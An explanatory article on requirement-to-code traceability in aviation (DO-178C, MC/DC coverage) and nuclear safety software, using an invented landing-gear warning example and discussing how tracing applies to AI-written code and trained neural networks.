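# Traceability requirements in safety-critical software certification and their extension to AI

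## How software is traced from requirement to code

Aircraft, nuclear power plants, trains and medical devices depend on software whose failure can kill people. A regulator has to approve such software before it goes into service. For the most critical software, each part of the code must implement a reviewed requirement, and tests written from those requirements must have exercised it. Engineers record these connections as traces, each of which links two development items, such as a requirement and the code that implements it.

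Tracing software from requirement to code developed around code that people wrote by hand, and it may not suit two products of AI. One is program code written by language models, which often produce far more of it than a person would in the same time. The other is neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned in training instead of written instructions. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether the existing rules can cover either one, and much of the disagreement is about what purpose a trace serves.

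Civil aviation has one of the most detailed sets of traceability rules. Its central document is DO-178C, issued by the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE in December 2011. *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon and Ochem, 2025) describes it as the main basis on which authorities approve commercial airborne software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, of meeting the airworthiness regulations in its guidance *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The European regulator, EASA, does the same in *AMC 20-115D* (2017) and adds that anyone who chooses another way must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

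### A landing-gear warning

Suppose an aircraft maker wants a horn to sound when pilots are about to land with the wheels up. (The example is invented, and far smaller than any real system.) The engineers responsible for the aircraft as a whole write a system requirement:

- S1: Sound a warning whenever the aircraft is airborne, below 500 feet above the ground, and its landing gear is not down.

The software team turns this into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. George Romanski, who runs the certification company Verocel, told Wong, in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, that these should express the software's intended behaviour at its boundaries to the system. Here there are two:

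- H1: Turn the warning on when the aircraft is airborne, its height is below 500 feet and the gear is not down.
- H2: Turn the warning off when any of those three conditions stops holding.

Next come low-level requirements. A low-level requirement is detailed enough that a programmer can write code from it without further information. As Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain, this step goes hand in hand with design decisions, because engineers can split a requirement into smaller ones only once they have split the function into smaller functions. Our team has decided to get the height from a radio altimeter, an instrument that measures distance to the ground, and writes:

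- L1: Take the height from the radio altimeter.
- L2: Set the warning to ON if the aircraft is airborne, the height is less than 500 and the gear is not down.
- L3: Set the warning to OFF if any part of the condition in L2 is false.
- L4: While the altimeter signal is invalid, keep the last valid height.

A programmer then writes five lines, which the computer runs many times a second. The symbol `&&` means "and", and `!` means "not".

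```
1  if (altimeter_valid) height_ft = altimeter_ft;
2  if (airborne && height_ft < 500 && !gear_down)
3      warning = ON;
4  if (mute_switch)
5      warning = OFF;
```

Meanwhile a tester writes requirements-based tests. A requirements-based test comes from a requirement, without reference to how the programmer wrote the code. Each of these starts with the horn silent unless it states otherwise:

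- T1: The altimeter sends 400 feet. The stored height should be 400.
- T2: Airborne, 400 feet, gear not down. The horn should sound.
- T3: On the ground, 0 feet, gear not down. Silence.
- T4: Airborne, exactly 500 feet, gear not down. Silence.
- T5: Airborne, 400 feet, gear down. Silence.
- T6: The horn is sounding and the gear then comes down. The horn should stop.
- T7: The last valid height was 800 feet and the altimeter signal fails. The stored height should stay at 800.

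T4 shows why the tests come from the requirements. If the programmer had typed "less than or equal to 500" in line 2, a tester working from the code would have expected the horn at exactly 500 feet, and the test would have passed. A tester working from H1 would have expected silence and caught the error. T7 is a robustness test, which feeds the software abnormal input. Some teams used to treat robustness tests as extras that needed no requirement. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a comparison of the standard with its predecessor, the revision made clear that these tests must also come from requirements.

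### What the trace table catches

Someone now puts the links in a table. H1 and H2 both trace up to S1.

| Row | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 | L1 (read the height) | line 1 | T1 |
| 2 | H1 | L2 (the three conditions) | lines 2–3 | T2, T3, T4, T5 |
| 3 | H2 | L3 (turn the warning off) | none | T6 |
| 4 | none (derived) | L4 (keep the last valid height) | line 1 | T7 |
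| 5 | none | none | lines 4–5 (mute switch) | none |

Bidirectional traceability means that engineers can follow links from each requirement to its code and back, so they can find requirements that have no code and code that no requirement explains. DO-178C calls for these links but doesn't prescribe their format. Engineers can record them in a table or put the requirement's number in a comment above the code.

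Tracing from requirements to code reveals that L3, in row 3, has no code. The programmer forgot it, so lowering the gear does not stop the horn once it starts. Tracing from code to requirements turns up code in row 5 that no requirement calls for. Perhaps the programmer found the horn annoying in the simulator and added a switch to silence it. A pilot who left that switch on after the last flight would get no warning.

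The second fault is harder to find by testing. T6 fails, so the team would have discovered the missing code without any table. But no requirement mentions a mute switch, so no requirements-based test covers it, and every other test passes with the switch off. The fault can be exposed by the backward trace or by structural coverage, which measures which parts of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. In this case, it would show that line 5 never ran.

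Under NASA's *SWE-052*, the agency's rule on traceability for its own software, the project team and assurance staff discuss "orphan" items, which trace to no requirement. If they decide an item is necessary, they add the missing requirement. If nobody can justify the code, DO-178C's default for "extraneous code", meaning code that results from an error, is to remove it.

Tracing does not prove that the code is right. Aravantinos and Diehl describe a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, and say it at least makes people think about why a piece of code is there. A trace is also easy to fake. If the programmer had typed "L2" next to lines 4 and 5, the hole in row 5 would have disappeared from the table and the mute switch would have stayed in the aircraft. So somebody has to read the two linked items and judge whether one satisfies the other.

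### The requirement that nobody above asked for

L4 also has no parent, but for a legitimate reason. S1 does not specify what the software should do when the altimeter fails, so the team had to choose. Such a choice is a derived requirement, which arises from a design decision and goes beyond what the level above specifies.

Holding the last good reading is probably harmless for a dropout of half a second, but it is dangerous if the altimeter fails permanently. If it fails at 800 feet, the stored height stays at 800 while the aircraft descends. The condition in line 2, a height below 500, is never met, so no warning sounds and the pilots land on the fuselage. The software has still met all its requirements, and T7 passes.

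The software team is badly placed to judge this because it depends on the aircraft: how often altimeters fail, whether a second one is on board and whether the crew would notice. These questions belong to the safety assessment, the system-level analysis of what can fail, how badly and how often. DO-178C therefore has developers pass derived requirements, with the reason for each, to the people doing that assessment. For L4, the assessors might accept the choice or ask for a caption telling the crew that the warning is out of service.

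Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning implicit in DO-178C in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA. Nearly everything in DO-178C concerns correctness, meaning whether the software does what its requirements state, but in general correct software need not be safe. They concluded that safety can be inferred from correctness in aviation only because a separate process supplies the safety requirements and examines the derived ones. If the requirements are bad, following DO-178C may well produce software that faithfully implements them.

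### How much tracing, and for which software

Only some certified software must have every line traced to a requirement. The duty depends on the software level, a grade from A to E that sets how much evidence the developers need. The safety assessment sets the level according to how bad the consequences of a software fault could be. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* lists the classes of failure, which run from catastrophic down to no safety effect.

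| Level | Worst effect of a fault | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| E | no safety effect | nothing |
| D | minor | high-level requirements traced to system requirements; tests against the high-level requirements |
| C | major | low-level requirements; traces from these up to the high-level requirements and down to source code; a check that tests ran every statement |
| B | hazardous | independence for many of the main checks; a stricter coverage measure |
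| A | catastrophic | more independence; the strictest coverage measure, MC/DC |

Independence means that someone other than the author of an item verifies it. A programmer who misread "below 500" when writing line 2 is likely to misread it again when checking the line. Holloway and Graydon list ten checks that need independence at level B, not counting those on test coverage. One is whether the source code complies with the low-level requirements.

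At level D, developers need not submit evidence of low-level requirements or source code. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B*, DO-178C dropped the objectives requiring this evidence largely so that applicants could use purchased software whose vendors do not share the source code. Developers must still be able to rebuild the program.

Suppose the safety assessment classes a missing landing-gear warning as major, which makes the software level C. The team then has to fill in the whole table. If the assessment classed it as minor, the software would be level D and the two middle columns could stay empty. T6 would still fail and reveal the missing code. But the mute switch could go unnoticed, because nobody would have to trace the code or measure coverage. L4 could also go unnoticed, because at level D the team has to report only the high-level derived requirements. Nothing in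 the software process itself would correct a wrong level.

Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its supporting document for stated reasons why these duties belong to these levels, and mostly found none. They report that the committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on how to assign them to levels. Anyone extending the scheme to a new kind of software therefore has to work out which duties matter without much help from the text.

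### When something changes

The links are also useful when approved software has to change. Suppose the aircraft maker wants the horn to sound below 700 feet. The FAA expects a change impact analysis before the software is changed, to identify which requirements, code, tests and safety claims the change affects. The analysis can start from the table, where S1 leads to H1, H1 to L2, and L2 to line 2 and to T4, whose expected result at 500 feet must change from silence to the horn sounding. The table does not show whether the assessors who accepted L4 for a 500-foot warning would accept it for a 700-foot one, so someone has to ask them.

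Standards for rail (EN 50716), cars (ISO 26262) and medical devices (IEC 62304) follow the same broad pattern, as does NASA's rule for space software. They link requirements to tests and require more evidence where failure would do more harm. Under NASA's rule, projects in classes A to C must trace requirements all the way to the code. Class D projects must trace them to hazards, tests and known faults, but not to design or code.

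### Code that AI writes, and models that training produces

If a language model had written the five lines, a reviewer could still trace them. The reviewer could compare the number 500 in line 2 with L2, and the mute switch would leave the same gap in row 5. AI-written code does raise questions about who counts as its author, how far to trust the tool that wrote it, and whether reviewers can keep up.

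A trained model, such as a neural network, differs from ordinary code because its behaviour is set by numbers learned from data. For example, the maker might replace the sensor on the landing gear with a camera under the fuselage and train a network on thousands of photographs, each labelled "down" or "not down". The program would gain a line that passes the camera image to the network and stores the answer in `gear_down`. That line would be easy to trace to a requirement. The code inside the network is also readable, but it only multiplies and adds, and the same code could run with numbers learned for another task, such as recognising cats. The network distinguishes a lowered wheel from a raised one through its learned numbers, called weights, which Aravantinos and Diehl class as memory values and not as code. Nobody wrote a low-level requirement for what a lowered wheel looks like in pixels,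 so the middle columns of the table have no entries of the usual kind.

A language model might write the program that trains a neural network to process camera images. A reviewer could trace that program line by line like any other, but could not trace the resulting weights this way because they are a long list of numbers.

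## The case for tracing every line: civil aviation

No team can test aircraft software on every input it might receive in flight. The NASA guide *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a decision with 36 inputs, each either true or false. Testing every combination would take 2³⁶ tests, or about 69 billion, which at 100 tests a second would last almost 22 years. Decisions this large are rare. Of some 20,000 logical expressions in five level A systems from two aircraft models of 1995, about 16,500 had a single condition and two had at least 36.

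Software also stores information from earlier inputs. The landing-gear horn software keeps the last valid height, so its behaviour depends on the order of the readings as well as their values.

Makers of physical parts can test a sample and estimate how often the rest will fail. Hayhurst and colleagues argue that this method does not work for software, and that nobody has found an objective measure of software quality to replace it. Under the aviation standard, confidence therefore comes from knowing why each piece of code exists and checking that tests based on that purpose exercise it, rather than from the number of tests.

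The committee explained its reasoning in a supporting document, which the tutorial quotes. Requirements-based tests can show that software does what it should, but they can miss unintended functions such as the mute switch, so the committee added structural coverage. If the tests show that every intended function works, and coverage analysis shows that those tests reached all the code, the code is much less likely to contain an unintended function. The committee claimed only "a greater level of confidence", not proof. It also counted a line as "exercised" only if the line ran and someone compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. Without a trace, a tester who sees the mute switch work has no requirement to compare it with.

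Reviewing the requirements and their tests is not enough, because one requirement can lead to different programs. If the requirement is to set x to twice y, one programmer may write `2 * y`, another `y + y` and a third `y / 0.5`. Testers working from the requirement do not know which version the programmer will write, and tests that are thorough for one design may leave parts of another untested.

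### From requirements to machine code

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which state what developers must show, and suggested activities for meeting them. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that a developer may choose other activities if the evidence still shows that each objective has been met. AdaCore, a company that sells programming tools to the industry, lists most of the objectives in its *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives*. The first objectives cover planning. Before writing any software, the team chooses its methods, tools and coding standards and records them in plans that the regulator can see.

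Next, the team develops high-level requirements from the system requirements and passes any derived requirements to the safety assessment. Reviewers check that each requirement complies with the system requirement above it, is accurate, does not contradict the others and can be tested.

In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) carried out this step for a case study in which they built level B software to steer drones away from other aircraft. They linked every high-level requirement to a system requirement. Then they checked a mathematical model of the requirements and found that the software could detect a threat without ordering any manoeuvre. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should start, and another did not specify which of several threats took priority. The trace table was already complete and had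 not prevented the gap. The team rewrote both requirements and added two derived ones, with reasons for them. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then went through them with a checklist.

Designers write the low-level requirements and the architecture, which sets out how the software is divided into parts and how data and control flow between them. Reviewers compare the low-level requirements with the high-level ones and check that the algorithms are accurate. Programmers then write the source code, and reviewers compare it with the low-level requirements and the architecture.

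A compiler translates source code into object code, the instructions that a processor carries out. A linker then joins the object code files into the executable that the aircraft's computer loads. Testers test the executable against the high-level and low-level requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs, so the tests also cover the compiler's output.

Traces also cover testing. A tester writes a test case (the inputs and the expected result), writes a procedure for running it, and records the result. According to Pothon, traces between requirements and test cases reveal requirements with no test case, traces between cases and procedures reveal cases with no procedure, and traces between procedures and results reveal tests that nobody ran.

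The main trace and coverage objectives apply as follows. The last column gives the levels at which someone other than the author must do the checking.

| What the developer must show | Levels | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| High-level requirements trace to system requirements | A, B, C, D | none |
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements | A, B, C | A, B |
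| Low-level requirements trace to high-level requirements | A, B, C | none |
| Source code complies with low-level requirements | A, B, C | A, B |
| Source code traces to low-level requirements | A, B, C | none |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | A, B, C, D | A |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | A, B, C | A |
| Tests ran every statement | A, B, C | A, B |
| Tests made every decision come out both ways | A, B | A, B |
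| Tests achieved MC/DC | A | A |
| Object code that does not trace to source code is correct | A | A |

DO-178C requires independence at levels A and B for checking whether the lower item complies with the upper one, but at no level for the easier check that the traces exist. This fits the drone software case, where the links were easy to supply and the fault was in the content of the requirements.

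### How a voluntary document became binding

DO-178C is optional, but a company that chooses it must follow the FAA guidance in all applicable respects, including by meeting every objective for its software level. The company submits some of the evidence and must produce the rest on request. In Europe, a company that wants to use another method needs EASA's approval for each product. The FAA still listed its guidance as active in March 2026, and that October EUROCAE offered *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*, a course on the European edition of DO-178C.

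The first version, DO-178, came out in 1982 and classified software as critical, essential or non-essential. DO-178A followed in 1985 with levels 1 to 3. It called for tests based on the structure of the code, but didn't define which kind or how much each level needed. DO-178B, published in December 1992, introduced the current lettered levels. It dropped structure-based testing and called for developers to measure how much of the code's structure their requirements-based tests had reached. In December 2004 RTCA and EUROCAE set up a committee to revise it. Pothon reports that the committee thought DO-178B had struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and meant to update it "without raising the bar". DO-178C appeared seven years later. It made trace data a separate item of evidence, required the links to work in both directions and added the object-code objective in the last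 row of the table. The older versions are still in use. Under the FAA guidance, a company can, on certain conditions, keep modifying software under the version that first applied to it. Software developed to DO-178A's level 2 can be used at level B but not at level A.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

The three coverage measures differ in how closely they look at decisions. Line 2 of the landing-gear program contains a decision made of three conditions:

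```
2  if (airborne && height_ft < 500 && !gear_down)
3      warning = ON;
```

From level C up, tests must achieve statement coverage, which means running every statement at least once. T2 alone (airborne, 400 feet, gear not down) covers these two lines. But if the programmer had joined the conditions with "or" instead of "and", T2 would still pass, and the horn would sound for the whole flight. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues quotes the software-testing writer Glenford Myers, who called this measure "so weak that it is generally considered useless". Statement coverage does, however, expose the mute switch.

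Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. T2 makes the decision in line 2 true, and T3, with the aircraft on the ground, makes it false. Those two tests would give the same results if line 2 checked only whether the aircraft was airborne, so they don't show that the height and gear checks work.

At level A the tests must also achieve MC/DC, which requires them to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The team already has the tests it needs, because the tester wrote them from H1:

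| Test | Airborne | Below 500 feet | Gear not down | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | true | true | true | sounds |
| T3 | **false** | true | true | silent |
| T4 | true | **false** | true | silent |
| T5 | true | true | **false** | silent |

T2 and T3 differ only in whether the aircraft is airborne, and the horn sounds in one but not the other, so the pair isolates that condition. T2 and T4 isolate the height in the same way, and T2 and T5 isolate the gear. Hayhurst and Veerhusen pair the tests of a three-input "and" the same way in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

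Three conditions have eight possible combinations, and MC/DC needs four fewer tests than that. In each of the four omitted combinations at least two conditions are false, as when the aircraft is on the ground with its gear down. Changing any one condition would still leave another false, which is enough to keep the horn silent, so these tests could not show the effect of a single condition. The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. A decision with *n* separate inputs generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for every combination. For the decision with 36 inputs, that is 37 tests instead of about 69 billion.

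This scheme is harder to apply when an input appears more than once in a decision. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", for example, DO-178B counts each appearance of A as a separate condition. Its definition of MC/DC required testers to vary one condition while holding all the others fixed, but changing the first A also changes the second. Regulators already accepted a variant called masking MC/DC, which lets other conditions change if the logic shows that they could not have affected the result. DO-178C made this official. Pothon suggests that the new definition was unclear, since the committee had to update a discussion paper to explain it.

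MC/DC also does not guarantee that the logic is right. Hayhurst and Veerhusen give four tests that satisfy it for both "A and (B or C)" and "(A and B) or C". Both expressions give the same results on all four, so the tests would miss a misplaced bracket.

### When the tests miss some code

A coverage report shows which code the tests missed, and engineers have to find out why. DO-178C gives four possible causes, and each has its own remedy. They could all arise in the landing-gear program:

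- The tests fall short. If the tester had forgotten T7, no test would have made the altimeter signal invalid, and the check in line 1 would never have come out false. The tester goes back to L4 and writes the missing test.
- A requirement is missing. Perhaps pilots do need to silence the horn, for instance when the gear is stuck and they have to land without it. The team writes a requirement for the mute switch, sends it to the safety assessment as a derived requirement and tests the switch against it.
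- The code is extraneous, so the team removes it. DO-178B had only the narrower term "dead code", for code that can never run, which would not fit a working mute switch. Unwanted source code may stay if the team shows that none of it gets into the executable and has procedures to keep it out of later releases.
- The code is there on purpose, but this aircraft is not supposed to run it. The maker may sell the same software for a second model that has a mute button. This is deactivated code.

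Deactivated code needs more preparation than the other three. According to Pothon, it must trace to requirements, and developers must declare it in their plans from the start. They develop the code in the same way as the rest of the software and design a mechanism that stops it from switching on by accident. If no version of the product will ever run the code, the team may be able to develop it at a lower software level or verify it less.

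Sometimes the gap points to an error that every test has missed. In one of the tutorial's exercises, a requirement calls for a true output when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, but the programmer types B where A should be. Four tests that reviewers had accepted as adequate all pass, but the coverage analysis shows that they never properly exercised the "exactly one" part of the code. If a tester returns to the requirement and adds the case where A and C are true and B is false, that test fails.

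A quicker way to close a gap is to read the code and write a test that makes it run. Someone who sees that line 5 never ran could write a test in which the horn is sounding, the mute switch is on and the expected result is silence. The test would pass, the coverage report would show no gap, and the mute switch would stay in the aircraft. This is why only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage under DO-178C.

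A tester who works from the code may accept its errors as correct, as with the 500-foot limit in T4. The committee's supporting document warns that such a tester will also not think to test a requirement that the code leaves out, as the landing-gear program leaves out L3. High coverage does not reveal such omissions. If the programmer had forgotten to check the gear in line 2, the horn would sound below 500 feet on every landing, but T2, T3 and T4 would still satisfy MC/DC for the two remaining conditions. Only T5, which the tester wrote from the requirement, would fail.

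### Code that the compiler adds

Developers usually measure coverage on source code, but the aircraft runs object code, and the two do not match line for line. A compiler may turn one statement into many instructions and may add others that correspond to nothing the programmer wrote, such as a check that a number fits the space set aside for it. The tutorial cites testing specialist Boris Beizer's estimate that tests that run every source statement in a logic-heavy program might run 75% or less of its object code.

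At level A, developers must analyse whether the compiler, linker or any other tool used to generate the executable has added code that does not trace directly to the source. Pothon notes that both branches and side effects matter in this analysis. Developers must verify that any such added code is correct. They do not have to repeat the whole MC/DC analysis on the object code, although Hayhurst and colleagues report that many people believed they did. They also do not have to inspect every instruction, because they can base the traceability analysis on a representative set of source-code sequences and the object code the compiler generates from them.

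DO-178B already called for this analysis in its text but did not list it in the tables of objectives, and it covered only the compiler. In DO-178C, the committee made the analysis a separate objective and extended it to the other tools, but did not specify what the extra verification should consist of. Developers who want to skip checks on a tool's output need to qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it can be relied on.

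### What developers thought of the cost

By the late 1990s the FAA had received many complaints about the cost of software approval, often citing MC/DC. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, surveyed people in the United States who had worked with DO-178B. They sent more than 200 questions to over 400 developers, aircraft manufacturers and engineers whom the FAA had authorised to review software, and 300 people replied. No public list of these people existed, so the team could not draw a random sample and recruited through companies instead.

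Only respondents with level A experience, about 60% of the total, answered the questions on MC/DC. Of these, 55.5% called it moderately difficult and 23% extremely difficult. Its cost was rated substantial by 67.5% and nearly prohibitive by another 7%. While 47.5% thought it somewhat or extremely valuable, 50% thought it had marginal value or none. Most said it rarely or never found errors.

Some of the expense may have come from doing structural coverage in ways the standard did not intend. About a third of respondents said they did it independently of requirements-based testing, which defeats its purpose as a check on those tests. Thirteen people with level A experience said they had not performed MC/DC on either source or object code, although the standard required it. The survey team recommended a tutorial, and NASA published one two years later. Several respondents had cut their costs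 with automated tools, and many others asked for cheaper ones, so figures from 1999 probably overstate the burden today. The extra cost of MC/DC may have been modest even at the time. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 2000 case study by Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson, which found that MC/DC was not significantly more expensive than lower levels of coverage.

The survey asked similar questions about tracing and independence, and the answers were much more favourable:

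| Practice | Cost substantial or worse | Somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do as much, or almost, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 74.5% | 47.5% | 24% |
| Tracing | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Independence | 48% | 82% | 58.5% |

These are opinions from people whose companies had already paid to set up the processes, but the respondents readily criticised MC/DC, and most would have kept tracing even if it were not required. Besides checking that every requirement had been covered, 91% used traces in regression analysis, which looks for things a change might have broken, and 81% in change impact analysis.

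## The case for tracing every line: nuclear power plants

A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they leave safe limits. Unlike aircraft software, which runs on every flight, a protection system may wait a long time before it has to act, so everyday operation gives little evidence that it would work. Nuclear regulators, like aviation regulators, want the most critical code to trace to requirements. They also ask for more independent checking than aviation regulators do, and for programs simple enough to check.

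*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, is the joint position of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries. It has no legal force of its own. It uses "shall" for practices that every member considers necessary and "should" for practices that most members support.

### Rare demands and shared faults

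Engineers rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. Suppose the target is one failure in 10,000 demands, and testers try to demonstrate it by simulating accidents. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that *p* is no worse than 1 in 10,000, they need enough tests to reduce that chance to 1%, which is about 4.6 ÷ *p*, or 46,000, without a failure. At ten minutes each, the tests would run for about 320 days.

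The task force gives a similar figure, in the order of 50,000, and adds that each test must reproduce how the plant would behave in a real fault. This may require a simulator that itself needs checking. A target ten times stricter would need ten times as many tests. The regulators therefore treat any claim below 1 in 10,000 for a single software-based system with "extreme caution". Testers also cannot assume that a program will work correctly between two tested values. An analogue instrument that reads correctly at 200 and 300 degrees will probably read correctly at 250, but a program may handle 250 differently.

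Plants guard against broken parts by installing several copies of the same equipment, called channels. If a component wears out in one channel, the others still work. But a software fault is present in every copy, so one set of readings can make all the channels fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If three computers ran the landing-gear program, all of them would fail to silence the horn because the programmer forgot L3.

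One defence is diversity, or doing the same job in different ways. The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has two shutdown systems. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, explain that each system has three identical "trip computers", which decide when to shut the reactor down. The two systems differ in their hardware, programming languages, development teams and physical means of stopping the reactor. A fault in one program could disable all three computers in its system, but the three in the other system run a different program.

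It is hard to know how much this helps. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. If both always fail on the same demands, the pair is no better than one system. The task force cites research showing that independence cannot be assumed even when separate teams write the programs. Both teams may struggle with the same difficult part of the problem, or work from the same faulty requirement.

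The regulators want diverse systems to detect trouble from different physical measurements whenever possible, such as temperature in one and pressure in the other. When one safety system uses a computer, most of the regulators recommend considering a simple backup that doesn't. The regulators don't let diversity make up for weak evidence about either program. A company cannot combine four systems that each fail once in ten demands and claim that together they fail only once in 10,000.

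### Categories A, B and C

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, sorts a nuclear plant's functions into three safety categories. Category A covers the most critical, such as shutting down the reactor or removing the heat its core still produces afterwards. Categories B and C cover functions that matter less to safety. An analysis of the whole plant determines each function's category, much as the safety assessment determines the software level in aviation. If a system performs functions from several categories, the highest category applies to that system.

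IEC 60880 covers category A software. In June 2026, the edition on sale was the second (IEC, 2006), with no amendments listed. A joint edition intended to replace it (IEC/IEEE, 2026) reached the final-draft stage in January 2026. The draft reflects 20 years of change in software engineering and would also serve users of the American IEEE standards. IEC 62138 covers categories B and C, and its second edition (IEC, 2018) replaced the first (IEC, 2004).

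For category A, the task force calls for every mandatory requirement of IEC 60880. It also gives an example, which it describes as incomplete, of how the demands on new software might differ between categories:

| Subject | Category A | Categories B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | complete, clear and auditable | the same |
| Tracing | specifications traced through development | safety functions identifiable in the specification |
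| Verification | after each design phase, by an independent team | after each development phase |
| Testing of the finished system | by an independent team | by an independent team |
| Assessment from outside the project | yes | not listed |
| Common-cause failure | analysis and defences | the same |
| Development tools | validated | validated |

The regulators insist that the lower categories do not permit worse software. In their view, nobody can measure a program's quality or adjust it to a chosen level, so the categories determine how much evidence a company needs. They admit that deciding which demands to relax is difficult, as it is in aviation.

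### What category A software has to show

As in aviation, code must trace to the software requirements, and each verification result must trace back to the requirement it concerns. Engineers must also trace each test of the complete system to a system requirement. The task force asks for tests that run every line of code and every call from one module to another, but its list of coverage requirements does not include MC/DC, which DO-178C requires at level A. The task force is more specific about inputs: testers must try the range of every input variable, and the values on either side of each limit or sudden change.

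The joint position also restricts how programmers write the code. The program should run in a fixed order as far as possible, and it must not allocate extra memory while running. Programmers must keep its modules and loops within set limits and put readability ahead of ease of writing. Designers should minimise the information the program keeps from one cycle to the next, to make the program easier to verify.

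That last rule would have helped with the landing-gear program, which leaves the horn on until something turns it off. A programmer could instead have worked out the warning afresh each time:

```
warning = airborne && height_ft < 500 && !gear_down;
```

This line satisfies both L2 and L3, so nobody could write the code for one and forget the other.

Independence requirements are stricter than in aviation, where DO-178C requires independence only for particular checks. For category A, people outside the design team must plan and carry out nearly all the verification. They record any significant exchange with the designers in writing. Those who test the complete system may report anomalies but may not suggest how to fix them. Assessors with no ties to the supplier and no part in buying the system then examine the final version and how the supplier produced it. Where practicable, they use different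 tools from the developers, since a shared tool could hide the same fault from both.

Tools that turn one form of the program into another, such as compilers, get similar scrutiny. A company must review a tool's output further before using it, unless it can show, among other things, that the tool accepts only valid input and preserves its meaning. If the company adopts a new version of a compiler, it has to retest the affected software or show that the machine code is unchanged. Most of the regulators also recommend translating the machine code back into a form that reviewers can compare with the specification.

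The joint position does not distinguish between major and minor software changes, because even a small mistake can affect safety. Whoever makes a change must list every part of the software and every data item it affects. Other qualified people then judge its effect on the plant's safety, and the company must update the safety documents before using the new version. Once the reactor contains fuel, most of the regulators want at most one software change to a safety system under way at a time.

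### The American route

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attends the task force's meetings but is not a member. It publishes the joint position as a technical report without adopting it, and relies on its own guides, which endorse standards from the engineering body IEEE. Regulatory Guide 1.152 endorses IEEE 7-4.3.2, on digital devices in reactor safety systems. IEEE 603 sets the general criteria for those systems, and IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation.

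In January 2026 the NRC proposed to write the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 into its rules, according to PRIA's *NRC Proposes Incorporating New IEEE Standard for Nuclear Safety* (2026). In March IEEE SA (2026), IEEE's standards arm, authorised work on a revision of IEEE 1012. By early June it had approved a new edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2. A new edition does not automatically change what the NRC accepts, because the NRC's guides endorse particular editions.

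American rules also address common-cause failure. NEI (2021), a draft by the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, describes three methods for ruling it out under the NRC's position at the time, one of which was diversity.

### Darlington: checking 20,000 lines by hand

Darlington's shutdown systems were the first in Canada to leave the decision to shut down a reactor entirely to software. One program had 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other 13,000 lines of Pascal, according to *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired employee of the utility, Ontario Hydro, who helped check the software. By 1987 Ontario Hydro had written the programs and tested them extensively, but the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, still lacked confidence in the software and in how the company had produced it. Many design documents did not exist, and the industry had no agreed definition of acceptable safety-critical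 software.

The board brought in the computer scientist David Parnas as an adviser. An earlier check by another method had not satisfied the board, and Ontario Hydro "reluctantly" agreed to a check based on tables. One team turned the requirements into tables that showed the correct output for every combination of conditions. A second team drew up tables of what the code did, and a third proved that the two sets matched. The teams had almost no software to help them.

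The landing-gear program is small enough to show how this works. Here "all three" means that the aircraft is airborne, below 500 feet and without its gear down:

| Condition | Horn, from the requirements | Horn, from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Mute switch off, all three true | on | on |
| Mute switch off, any of them false | off | **unchanged** |
| Mute switch on, all three true | on | **off** |
| Mute switch on, any of them false | off | off |

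The second row exposes the missing code for L3, and the third exposes the mute switch. The reviewers don't have to think of a test for either fault, but they must make sure the table is complete. Lawford and Wassyng give two rules: no two conditions may be true at once, and the conditions together must cover every case. The comparison would not reveal the danger in L4, which keeps the last valid height when the altimeter fails, because the code does exactly what L4 requires and the tables would agree.

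Kelly and many others on the team worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. The talk estimates the cost at about $18 million, calculated as 60 × 60 × 52 × $100, which seems to mean 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. That is roughly 187,000 hours, or nine per line of code. In one sample module, only 34 of the 433 lines were executable, and its tables filled about 21 pages. The complete set of tables filled 24 two-inch binders.

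Delay could have cost far more than the check itself. Kelly put the interest on the station's construction debt at about $1.8 million a day, so ten days of interest would have equalled the cost of the check. A working station could also have earned $3.8 million to $6.8 million a day from electricity. Kelly did not say how long the check delayed the station, if it did.

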